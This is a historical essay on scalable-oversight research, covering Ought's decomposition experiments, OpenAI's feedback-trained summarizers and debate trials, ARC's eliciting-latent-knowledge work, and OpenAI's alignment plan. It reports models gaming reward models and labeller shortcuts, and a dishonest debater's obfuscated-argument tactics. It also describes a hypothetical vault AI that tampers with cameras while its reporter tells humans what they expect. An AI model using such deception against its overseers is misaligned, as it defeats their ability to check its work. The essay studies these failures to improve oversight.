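Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5, which would be hard because judges would have to check many more steps. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, and a depth-5 tree that branched at the same rate would have about 150. If judges correctly passed a valid step 99% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a sound argument would survive all 150 checks only about 22% of the time. If an opponent had to pick one branch to attack, as in debate, judges would check just five steps and a sound argument would survive about 95% of the time. However, this method would catch a flawed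 argument only if the opponent could find the weak branch.

With one fixed cut-off, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. Judges also lacked context. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review made it fairly clear that they were older, but the clues were scattered and the rebuttal had to be a short quotation. Letting the second expert explain the objection might have fixed this case. It is harder to help judges notice what an argument leaves out, as with the summaries that left out the damp, because each judge sees only what someone has chosen to show.

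Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019, according to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*. The experiments showed that people can sometimes catch a bad argument by checking one piece of it, but that doing so was slow and unreliable with the methods Ought tried. They did not test the point on which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed. Amplification needs groups that can do what none of their members could do alone, such as writing the relativity textbook. One person can read an SAT passage or a film review in a few minutes, so even a perfect score would have shown only that a group can match one reader. The failures are also inconclusive, because Ought could not tell whether they came from the limits of decomposition or from unpractised players and unclear instructions.

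### From people to language models

Ought had always planned to replace its human participants with AI, but the models available in 2019 were too weak. It trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to split up questions such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system then searched Google for answers to the parts and combined them, getting about 30% of the questions right.

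Ought's next project, Elicit, began as a tool for forecasts that rely on human judgment because there is too little data for statistics. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) presented this as a way to test delegating thinking to AI. Feedback on a long-term forecast comes too late to train on, so Ought expected to need something beyond ordinary training, perhaps factored cognition or debate, which it called "yet unproven". Ought soon changed direction again, and in December 2020 a LessWrong post by jungofthewon (2020), *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, sought testers for a version of Elicit built on OpenAI's newer and larger model. In *AMA Ought*, an August 2022 question session, the staff explained that a lack of good research held back many forecasts more than a lack of forecasting tools did.

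In April 2022, *The Plan for Elicit* reported that Elicit had more than 1,500 monthly users. Elicit combined about ten smaller tasks to find academic papers, answer questions about them and summarize their findings. Ought presented this design as a contribution to alignment. Ought's essay *The spectrum* (2022), also known as *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, distinguishes two ways to build a system. Developers can adjust the whole system according to how well its final results score, or they can check that each step is the right thing to do. Engineers took the second approach with the James Webb Space Telescope. They had never launched one before, but they trusted it because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

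Ought gave two main arguments for supervising the process. First, some questions, such as what a policy will do over thirty years, have no outcomes to train on. Second, if developers don't train on an outcome measure, the system can't learn to game it. The second argument is weaker than it seems, because someone still has to approve the steps, and a system could learn to produce steps that merely look sensible. Ought also said that the fundamental problem was reducing long tasks to short, independently meaningful ones. This is factored cognition, and Ought's experiments had not settled whether it works. Ought conceded that in vision and language, systems trained as a whole had beaten more structured ones.

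The idea spread beyond Ought, including to work on mathematical reasoning. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, an Alignment Forum post, discusses Ought's essay. A note added to the post in January 2025 gives MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", as another name for the idea.

Ought also published tools for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model, including a tutorial called the *Factored Cognition Primer* and the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE). ICE recorded every call so that a developer could see which step had failed. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used ICE to improve Elicit's answers about scientific papers. They started with a crude split of the task, ran it on papers with known answers, fixed the step that failed and repeated.

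Accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial rose from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 test cases. Accuracy at reporting how many participants had kept to their treatment rose from 53% to 70%. The final program scored 98% at deciding whether a trial had used a placebo at all, up from 71% at the start, but a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%.

Reppert and colleagues had also written a careful chain of reasoning for the placebo question, which identified the groups in the trial and asked whether participants could tell which one they were in. This added almost nothing, and nearly all the gain came from asking the model about each paragraph separately. The researchers said that splitting up the reasoning mostly helped the model use long texts, an advantage that was likely to shrink as models got better at reading whole papers. They had the correct answers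 throughout, so the work did not test oversight of questions whose answers nobody knows. They expected that without better infrastructure, training on outcomes would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

### Elicit becomes a company

In August 2022, Ought, then a team of ten, described its approach to alignment as "product-driven". Its staff said in the *AMA Ought* session that a product gave them faster feedback. They also hoped to show that building AI from understandable steps was useful enough that others would copy it even if they didn't care about safety.

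On 25 September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and that most of its staff had moved there. Ought's independent board (Christiano, Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt) approved the sale because Elicit could now raise money and grow, and because Ought's stake in the new company made the sale financially prudent. The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, but said that work might resume if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

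In the announcement on its website, Elicit says it "was born at Ought" and shares Ought's mission of scaling up good reasoning. Elicit had raised $9 million and reported that more than 200,000 researchers used it every month. The announcement does not mention factored cognition or the experiments on people. The most recent entry on Ought's *Updates* page announces the spin-off.

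## OpenAI's alignment team turns to language models, 2019–2021

OpenAI's alignment researchers wanted to try amplification and debate on real problems, which required AI systems that could handle ordinary language. In 2018 they had none good enough, so they tested amplification on puzzles and debate on pictures of digits. But language models were improving quickly, and from 2019 Christiano's group, the Reflection team, put much of its effort into training them on human feedback. The team did not expect the models of the day to be ready for a full debate. However, all three 2018 proposals would require people and models to communicate in words, so the team first had to find out whether the 2017 method worked on text.

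Most of this work was on summarization. No program can reliably score a summary, but a person who has read the text can say which of two summaries is better. Researchers can also make the task harder by choosing a longer text, since a Reddit post takes a minute or two to read and a novel takes days.

### Rewarding copied text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method to GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four possible responses to a piece of text, instead of comparing two clips.

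A language model can drift a long way from normal English in search of a high score, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to text $x$, $\rho$ is the probability that the original model would write $y$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model would. If training has made a summary ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for news articles, the summary loses 0.23 points. In a test with an automatic reward and no penalty, the model wrote strings of disconnected words that began "These These These sound flowed instantly".

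The method worked with little data for simple matters of style. When a model was trained on 5,000 comparisons to continue stories cheerfully, labellers preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88% of the time.

Training the model to summarise took 60,000 comparisons, and it learned mostly to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues called it a "smart copier" because it chose which sentences to copy, skipping greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they slightly preferred summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the source.

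Copied text is usually accurate, which is a good reason to prefer it. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying model's summaries were accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers had told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. The copying model's accuracy can explain why labellers preferred its summaries to those of other models, but not why they preferred them to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. When the researchers picked the best of four responses themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the labellers less than half the time.

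These labellers could see the whole text but apparently took a shortcut in judging it, and the model learned to exploit that shortcut. In 2017, the robot hand had similarly learned to exploit the camera angle, and viewers rewarded its false grasp because they could not see what was wrong.

In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the model to produce whatever labellers liked least. The same error reversed the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to halt a run, like the cord that workers in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the line.

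### Better labels and the limits of a reward model

A year later, the team fixed its labelling problems in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). It collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which left time to check them. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

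"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) used models built like GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained on feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. A larger feedback-trained model did better than both. Its summaries tended to be longer than the human-written ones, and labellers may like length for its own sake, but after a correction for length they still preferred the model's summaries about 65% of the time.

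The "better than human" result is weaker than it sounds, because the human summaries were the short versions that Reddit users had added to their own posts, and labellers gave only 23% of them full marks. The researchers also lacked a comparable number of carefully written summaries to train on, so they could not say how much of the gain came from comparisons and how much from better data. A later test by the same team, using short passages from books, partly settled this. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons was clearly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and the comparisons took a third of the time to collect.

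The researchers' most useful result for scalable oversight was a failure they produced on purpose. They trained a series of language models against an early version of the reward model, with a weaker penalty each time. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training, the predicted reward kept rising while people's actual preference for the summaries levelled off and then fell. Eventually, the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

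At first, the easiest way to raise the predicted reward is to write better summaries. Once those gains run out, the model raises it further by finding summaries that the reward model overrates. Leike and colleagues had seen the same thing in Atari games in 2018. The new experiment showed that it also happens in text, and that the model starts exploiting the reward model's errors only after a period of real improvement, so a developer who watches only the predicted reward cannot tell when to stop. When the team instead optimized ROUGE, a standard programmed measure that counts words shared with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

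Stiennon and colleagues could plot this curve because labellers could read a Reddit post and say which summary they really preferred. The researchers wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, and suggested training models to help.

### Summarizing whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize entire novels with help from labellers who had not read the books.

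A simple program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins the summaries in groups of about a dozen, the model summarizes each group, and this repeats until there is a single summary of the book. If each round shortens the text tenfold, a novel of 120,000 words becomes 12,000 words, then 1,200, then 120. A labeller comparing two versions of the final summary has to read only the 1,200 words it condenses, not the whole novel. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting comparisons from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much.

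"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" (Wu et al., 2021) came closer than any earlier work to applying amplification to a real task. Copies of the model read a book and wrote summaries that let a person judge work they would not otherwise have had time to judge. The person's judgments then trained the same model, which wrote the summaries for later rounds. Wu and colleagues described their method as a form of both iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling.

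The researchers left out two parts of Christiano's scheme. A fixed rule divided the text, so the labellers never decided how to split the problem. The researchers also skipped the last distillation step, which would have trained one model to summarize a whole book directly. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, far less than a novel.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which it could not have seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and just over 15% scored a 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They often left out important details, and many read like a list of events.

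Some of these faults came from splitting up the work. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal. It had only the passage and some earlier summaries, not the rest of the chapter, which makes the meaning clear. The labelling rules made such mistakes hard to catch. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so a summary at the next level up that repeated the proposal would have deserved full marks.

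A theme can also disappear. If resentment between two characters builds through small details in every chapter, each detail may be too minor to mention in the summary of its passage. Ought had the same problem with film reviews. Wu and colleagues thought a model that learned how to divide the book might do better, but would not solve every case.

Errors also built up from one level to the next, as Leike and colleagues had feared. Ratings for whole-book summaries were well below those for any single step. Extra training on the upper levels did not help as expected. A model trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as one trained on all of it, and the last model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the one before.

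Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether a group whose members each worked on a fragment of a problem could do what no member could do alone. The book study gives Christiano a little support, since a model that could read only a few pages at a time produced usable summaries of long novels. But summarizing a book is unusually easy to divide, because the text comes in order, most passages make some sense by themselves, and the work doesn't require inventing anything. Even so, the method lost much of what a single reader would have noticed.

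### Debates about physics

While part of the team trained models, another part tested debate on people, as Irving and Askell had proposed. The main researchers were Irving, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared their problem to hiring a physicist and paying for answers that look good to a layperson. The physicist could earn the money with lazy or wrong answers. If a set of rules could reward human experts for honesty, developers might use the same rules to train AI systems that know more than their overseers.

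Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means the rules allowed. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

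At first the debaters exchanged short messages, and workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, so the team replaced them with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The results were still unreliable. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or respond with another question.

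The researchers then fell into a routine. They held debates, worked out how the liar was winning, changed the rules to prevent it and started again. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed the main changes:

| How the dishonest debater got away with it | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Both sides state a few short claims and object to each other's, and the next round deals with one disputed point |
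| Making true claims that together suggest a false answer | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Using a word in two senses | Debaters can cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent |
| Raising the same point again and again to prolong the debate | A debater must give up part of its score to choose the next point |

Cross-examination shows how much care these rules needed. In one debate, the liar argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but the ice and trapped air together do not, and their combined displacement determines whether the water overflows. The liar could use whichever meaning of "the iceberg" suited the objection, and the honest debater had too few words to explain the trick.

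Under the new rule, the honest debater asks which meaning the liar intended, and a copy of the liar saved when it made the claim answers. The copy does not know which objection is coming. If it answers consistently, one part of the argument is plainly wrong, and if it does not, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Developers can save a copy of an AI system but not of a person, so in the trials a debater who thought the opponent's meaning had shifted could ask to return to the earlier round, settle the meaning and replay the debate from there.

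### The obfuscated argument

No rule change solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. The liar claims that it has no prime factors other than itself, because there are none below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater can prove that the number is not prime without finding its factors, and so knows that at least one of the two reasons is false. But the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which one, and to keep doing so as the range narrows.

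Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain why the factors are so hard to find. They were more worried about a recipe that seemed to work for every physics question they studied. The liar picks a supporting claim that is about 50% likely to be true even if the answer is wrong. Since the answer is wrong, either the claim is false or it does not support the answer, and nobody can tell which. The liar then defends that step in the same way, and so on. If the honest debater has to guess at each of ten levels, the chance of guessing right every time is

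$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

In the earlier example of counting primes, Bob could expose Alice in a few moves because he always knew which half of her count was wrong. In an obfuscated argument, he would not know which part was wrong.

The honest debater can tell the judge that an obfuscated argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell the two apart, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct. Rejecting all long arguments would not help either, because the honest ones were long too. One honest case had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

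An expert can know an answer is wrong without being able to find the mistake, often because the expert is relying on experience that can't be turned into steps a layperson could check. Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that an AI system might rely on a rule of thumb because it had worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the system would need a record of how well it had done on each example, and it would have no reason to keep one.

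The theory behind debate had avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and others had known for years that the assumption might cause trouble, but the trials showed that people could exploit it in ordinary language, without cryptography. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between realistic systems could be trusted only for arguments that were small enough to search for mistakes or that would hold up despite a few. If developers can check that many steps, they could skip the debate, have each debater write out its whole argument, and run a checker over it. Barnes and Christiano expected the same limit to affect amplification, which also relies on breaking an answer into steps.

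The evidence for this claim is weaker than its influence suggests. Barnes told Filan that the team had not firmly shown debaters can do this reliably. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised liar could make more. They did not report how often the arguments fooled judges. Such figures aren't needed to show that the problem is possible in principle, but they are needed to estimate how often it would arise in practice.

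Irving still considered this problem with debate unsolved in 2026, despite other researchers' attempts to fix it. He told 80,000 Hours that Barnes had quickly found and fixed one flaw after another, until "they found this flaw and they stuck on that one". He recalled that a liar could even use the honest debater's difficulty as an argument, by saying that an opponent who really knew of a flaw in the liar's case would point it out. Irving expected other scalable oversight methods to run into the same problem if developers used them on systems well beyond human ability.

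### Departures and a new leader

By April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate. She and Christiano now thought overseers would need a way to trust what a model had learned from data, as well as what it could argue for step by step. They expected theory or machine-learning experiments to be more useful for this than further trials with people.

Christiano, who was by then running OpenAI's language-model alignment team, left in early 2021 to work on theory. He founded the Alignment Research Center, whose best-known problem is eliciting latent knowledge, or how to get a model to report what it knows. Irving had already moved to DeepMind.

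Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with several former colleagues, including Tom Brown, who had worked on the GPT-2 study. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei had disagreed at OpenAI, in 2018 or 2019, about how far good behaviour would generalize to more capable systems. Amodei thought that developers could train a model to behave well, make it larger and expect it to keep behaving well. Irving expected something to change when models passed human ability, because none of the training data would come from above that level. He did not link this disagreement to Amodei's departure.

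Jan Leike, lead author on DeepMind's recursive reward modeling agenda, joined OpenAI in early 2021 to lead its alignment work. The book study, published that September, listed him and Christiano as the team's managers.

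## The Alignment Research Center and latent knowledge, 2021–2026

By the end of 2021, Christiano thought that amplification and debate would leave a gap even if they worked as intended. Both methods help an overseer by supplying reasons that a person can check. But gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to improve its predictions, whether or not a person could check the reasons behind them. The network may therefore learn things that never reach the overseer, however well people split up the question or argue about it. OpenAI's debate trials had already hinted at this problem when obfuscated arguments defeated debaters who knew the right answer. Christiano's new non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tried to close the gap with theory.

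In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A more powerful successor might be much cheaper to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Developers who insisted on the explanation would fall behind, and their competitors would have a network that made good predictions for reasons nobody understood. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assumed for the sake of argument that debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling all produced honest AI assistants. The predictions would still be unexplained, because honest assistants can pass on only what they can work out within a reasonable budget.

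### Learning what the network learned

Christiano had hoped to close the gap with imitative generalization, in which people take on the knowledge that a network would otherwise have learned. Call a possible addition to a person's beliefs $z$, and think of it as a long set of notes. Developers train a model to predict what a person who accepted those notes, and had AI help in using them, would say about each case. They then search for the notes that make the person's predictions most accurate:

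$$z^* = \arg\max_z \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

Here $P_H$ is the probability that the person, after reading the notes, gives to the true outcome $y_i$ of case $x_i$.

Suppose the cases are photographs of cellars and the outcomes are the repair bills that followed. A reader of good notes might learn that a white crust on brick means water is coming through the wall. The reader could then predict the bills and also answer a question the data never covered, such as whether a particular cellar is damp.

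But the best notes might be an enormous table of numbers to multiply by the brightness of each pixel, with no mention of walls or water. The reader could predict the bills perfectly and still have no idea whether the cellar was damp. Christiano and colleagues called this an ontology mismatch, in which a model's concepts do not correspond to the ones people care about. They worried most about messy mismatches, where the model's concepts have no neat relation to human ones. An overseer cannot use the network's knowledge without translating it into human concepts, so ARC turned to the translation.

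### The diamond in the vault

The 2021 report sets the problem in an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the defences, which are too complicated for the vault's owners to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and forecasts what the security camera will show. People rate the forecast videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the plan whose video has the highest predicted rating.

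Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or place a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect. The owners could install more cameras, but a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fooled those too.

The predictor, though, could hardly forecast the video correctly without representing the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such information instead of what a human evaluator would believe. ARC proposed training an extra component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training questions would come from simple cases in which people are sure of the answer.

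At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond (in training) | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
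| A thief takes it in plain view (in training) | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake image (after training) | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two give the same answers in training when the labels are correct, so the training data cannot favour either. If the labellers make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. In OpenAI's robot hand experiment, for example, a human simulator would have agreed with the viewers who wrongly thought the hand was holding the object.

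Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and the reporter only has to express it. They could not show that it would, and they did not test it experimentally.

### Two fixes and their counterexamples

ARC looked for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that training produces a bad reporter. The breaker does not have to show that such a world is likely. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they feared that a method that worked for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. The standard also let them reject ideas in an afternoon, without waiting for experiments. However, it may rule out methods that would work on every network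 anyone actually builds.

One builder's idea was to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the other people watching. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, check those and conclude that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it is not and supplies the correct label. Training on that label penalizes a reporter that imitates the observers but not the direct translator.

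The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter scores perfectly in training, but it will still miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. An operator helped by AI assistants, through debate or amplification, would catch more attacks. But the reporter could then imitate a person with those assistants, and it would fail wherever the predictor had learned something that the person and the assistants had not.

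Better data did not seem to be enough, so the builder tried penalizing the human simulator for how it reaches its answers. If the predictor computes events in order, a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. A human simulator needs the finished video, which might contain a clue such as a tear in the fake image. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for relying on the later stages of the predictor's computation.

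This fails if the thief is careful. Suppose the thief rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody could ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. The penalty therefore favors this reporter, even though it wrongly answers "safe" when the thief takes the diamond and nobody can notice.

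Christiano and colleagues could not, however, rule out that the right training data, combined with a penalty on the reporter's computing time, would favour the direct translator. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards a solution or clearly understand why the problem was hard.

In early 2022, ARC invited the public to take the builder's role. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any strategy that survived all the counterexamples found so far. A proposal could therefore win without solving ELK, as long as the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it. After reviewing 30 proposals, ARC made its first awards, totalling $70,000, to eight people, including Jacob Hilton, now its vice-president of research. It eventually received 197 proposals and reported awarding $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, with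 no prize larger than $20,000.

EleutherAI, another non-profit, took up the problem in a follow-up project. Its project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, says that the most common way to investigate what a model has learned is some variation on asking it. Asking alone would not expose a human simulator.

### Heuristic arguments

Late in 2022 ARC published "Formalizing the presumption of independence", about an open problem that it called central to its approach to ELK. The problem was how to explain a network's behaviour rigorously enough for a computer to use the explanation, without requiring a full mathematical proof. ELK itself was still unsolved, and ARC had hoped for more progress by then.

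Such an explanation might make the translation unnecessary. In training, the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. Developers who had an explanation of those forecasts could test whether it also covered a new one. A forecast that depended on a fake image would need a different explanation, so developers could reject the plan without knowing what was wrong with it. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

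The explanations would consist of heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a program that looks for catastrophic outputs raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of an alarm is

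$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Measuring this by running the system on random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Testing the three conditions separately takes about three million.

This estimate could be dangerously wrong because it presumes that the two conditions are independent. If the second condition always held whenever the first did, the true chance would be $10^{-12}$, a million times higher than estimated, and the system would look much safer than it was. ARC's answer is the no-coincidence principle, the belief that when such an estimate is badly wrong, there is always a structural reason, which a better argument could include.

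In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that most working mathematicians and physicists hold some form of this belief. Nobody has yet been able to act on it for neural networks. He can run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves simple mathematics problems, but he cannot predict the rate by analysing how the network works.

ARC does not expect people to read these explanations. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to understand. An algorithm would use it to estimate how the network behaves.

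### Beating random sampling

For years ARC had no good way to tell whether its estimates were improving. In 2025 it adopted a test called the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that researchers can reason from a system's structure to estimate anything they could estimate by running it on random inputs, at least as accurately and with the same amount of computation. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the team moved to simpler networks to work on the conjecture.

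The main result so far came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). They studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with randomly chosen weights. Their algorithm estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input. It starts with the inputs' averages, their spread and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes these statistics.

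The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and certain activation functions, the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough and the required error is small enough. In tests on networks 256 units wide, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

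The method's advantage over sampling was clearest for rare events. With about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would have had about a 1% chance of including such an event even once. This matters for safety because a system might behave catastrophically so rarely that no test catches it. AIcrowd, which is running a public contest with ARC to improve the algorithms, adds that a capable system is unlikely to fall for a staged temptation. The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

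However, Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no latent knowledge to elicit. When they used their estimates to train a very small network to copy another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They expect that handling trained networks will require recording structure as it forms during training. In 2025, ARC had reported substantial progress on networks with one trained layer, but no complete solution.

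*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by Michael Winer in June 2026, describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to turn the structure it observes during training into better estimates of how often a model will cause a catastrophe. ARC would then train the model to lower the estimated rate. Winer writes that the team does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying such structure. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to the original diamond problem, has mostly been set aside, and nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

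### Christiano in government and back at ARC

Christiano stepped back from ARC's daily work in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He worked there on testing advanced models, including for abilities relevant to national security.

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and continued to advise the government one day a week. *Returning to ARC* presents its research as a backup in case the methods most other researchers are working on stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. The plan depends on two bets. Christiano thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most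 ambitious goals in time at about 10%, but he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a good chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company he had left five years earlier. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there. In his government work, he recuses himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

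## OpenAI's AI critics and the Superalignment team, 2022–2024

By 2022 OpenAI was using RLHF to train the models it sold, but its alignment team, now under Leike, did not expect RLHF to be enough for much more capable AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, set out a three-part plan: train AI systems with human feedback, train AI systems to help people evaluate other systems, and finally train AI systems to do alignment research.

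The first part was going well. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions, needed about 20,000 hours of feedback and less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. People preferred it to a model 100 times larger that had not had this training. But most of its customers' tasks were easy for people to judge, and the team expected trouble with harder ones, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase.

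For the second part, the team relied mainly on recursive reward modeling. In one example, summaries helped people judge summaries of whole books. In another, a model browsed the web and supplied quotations so that people could check its factual claims.

The third part was a less ambitious goal. Christiano had looked for methods that would keep working however capable AI became. Leike, Schulman and Wu thought such a solution would be very difficult to find, and aimed instead for a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. People would review its work, which the three believed was much easier than producing it. That belief is open to doubt, because OpenAI's own researchers had needed long trials to show how obfuscated arguments could defeat debate, a method they had invented.

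The three authors listed several ways the plan could fail. AI assistance might amplify subtle biases in the assistant, and the least capable model that could help with alignment might already be dangerous. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses another risk, which Leike had raised in March 2022. Alignment research and ordinary machine-learning research involve much the same daily work, so a system that can do alignment research may speed up ordinary machine-learning research even more.

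### Models that criticize summaries

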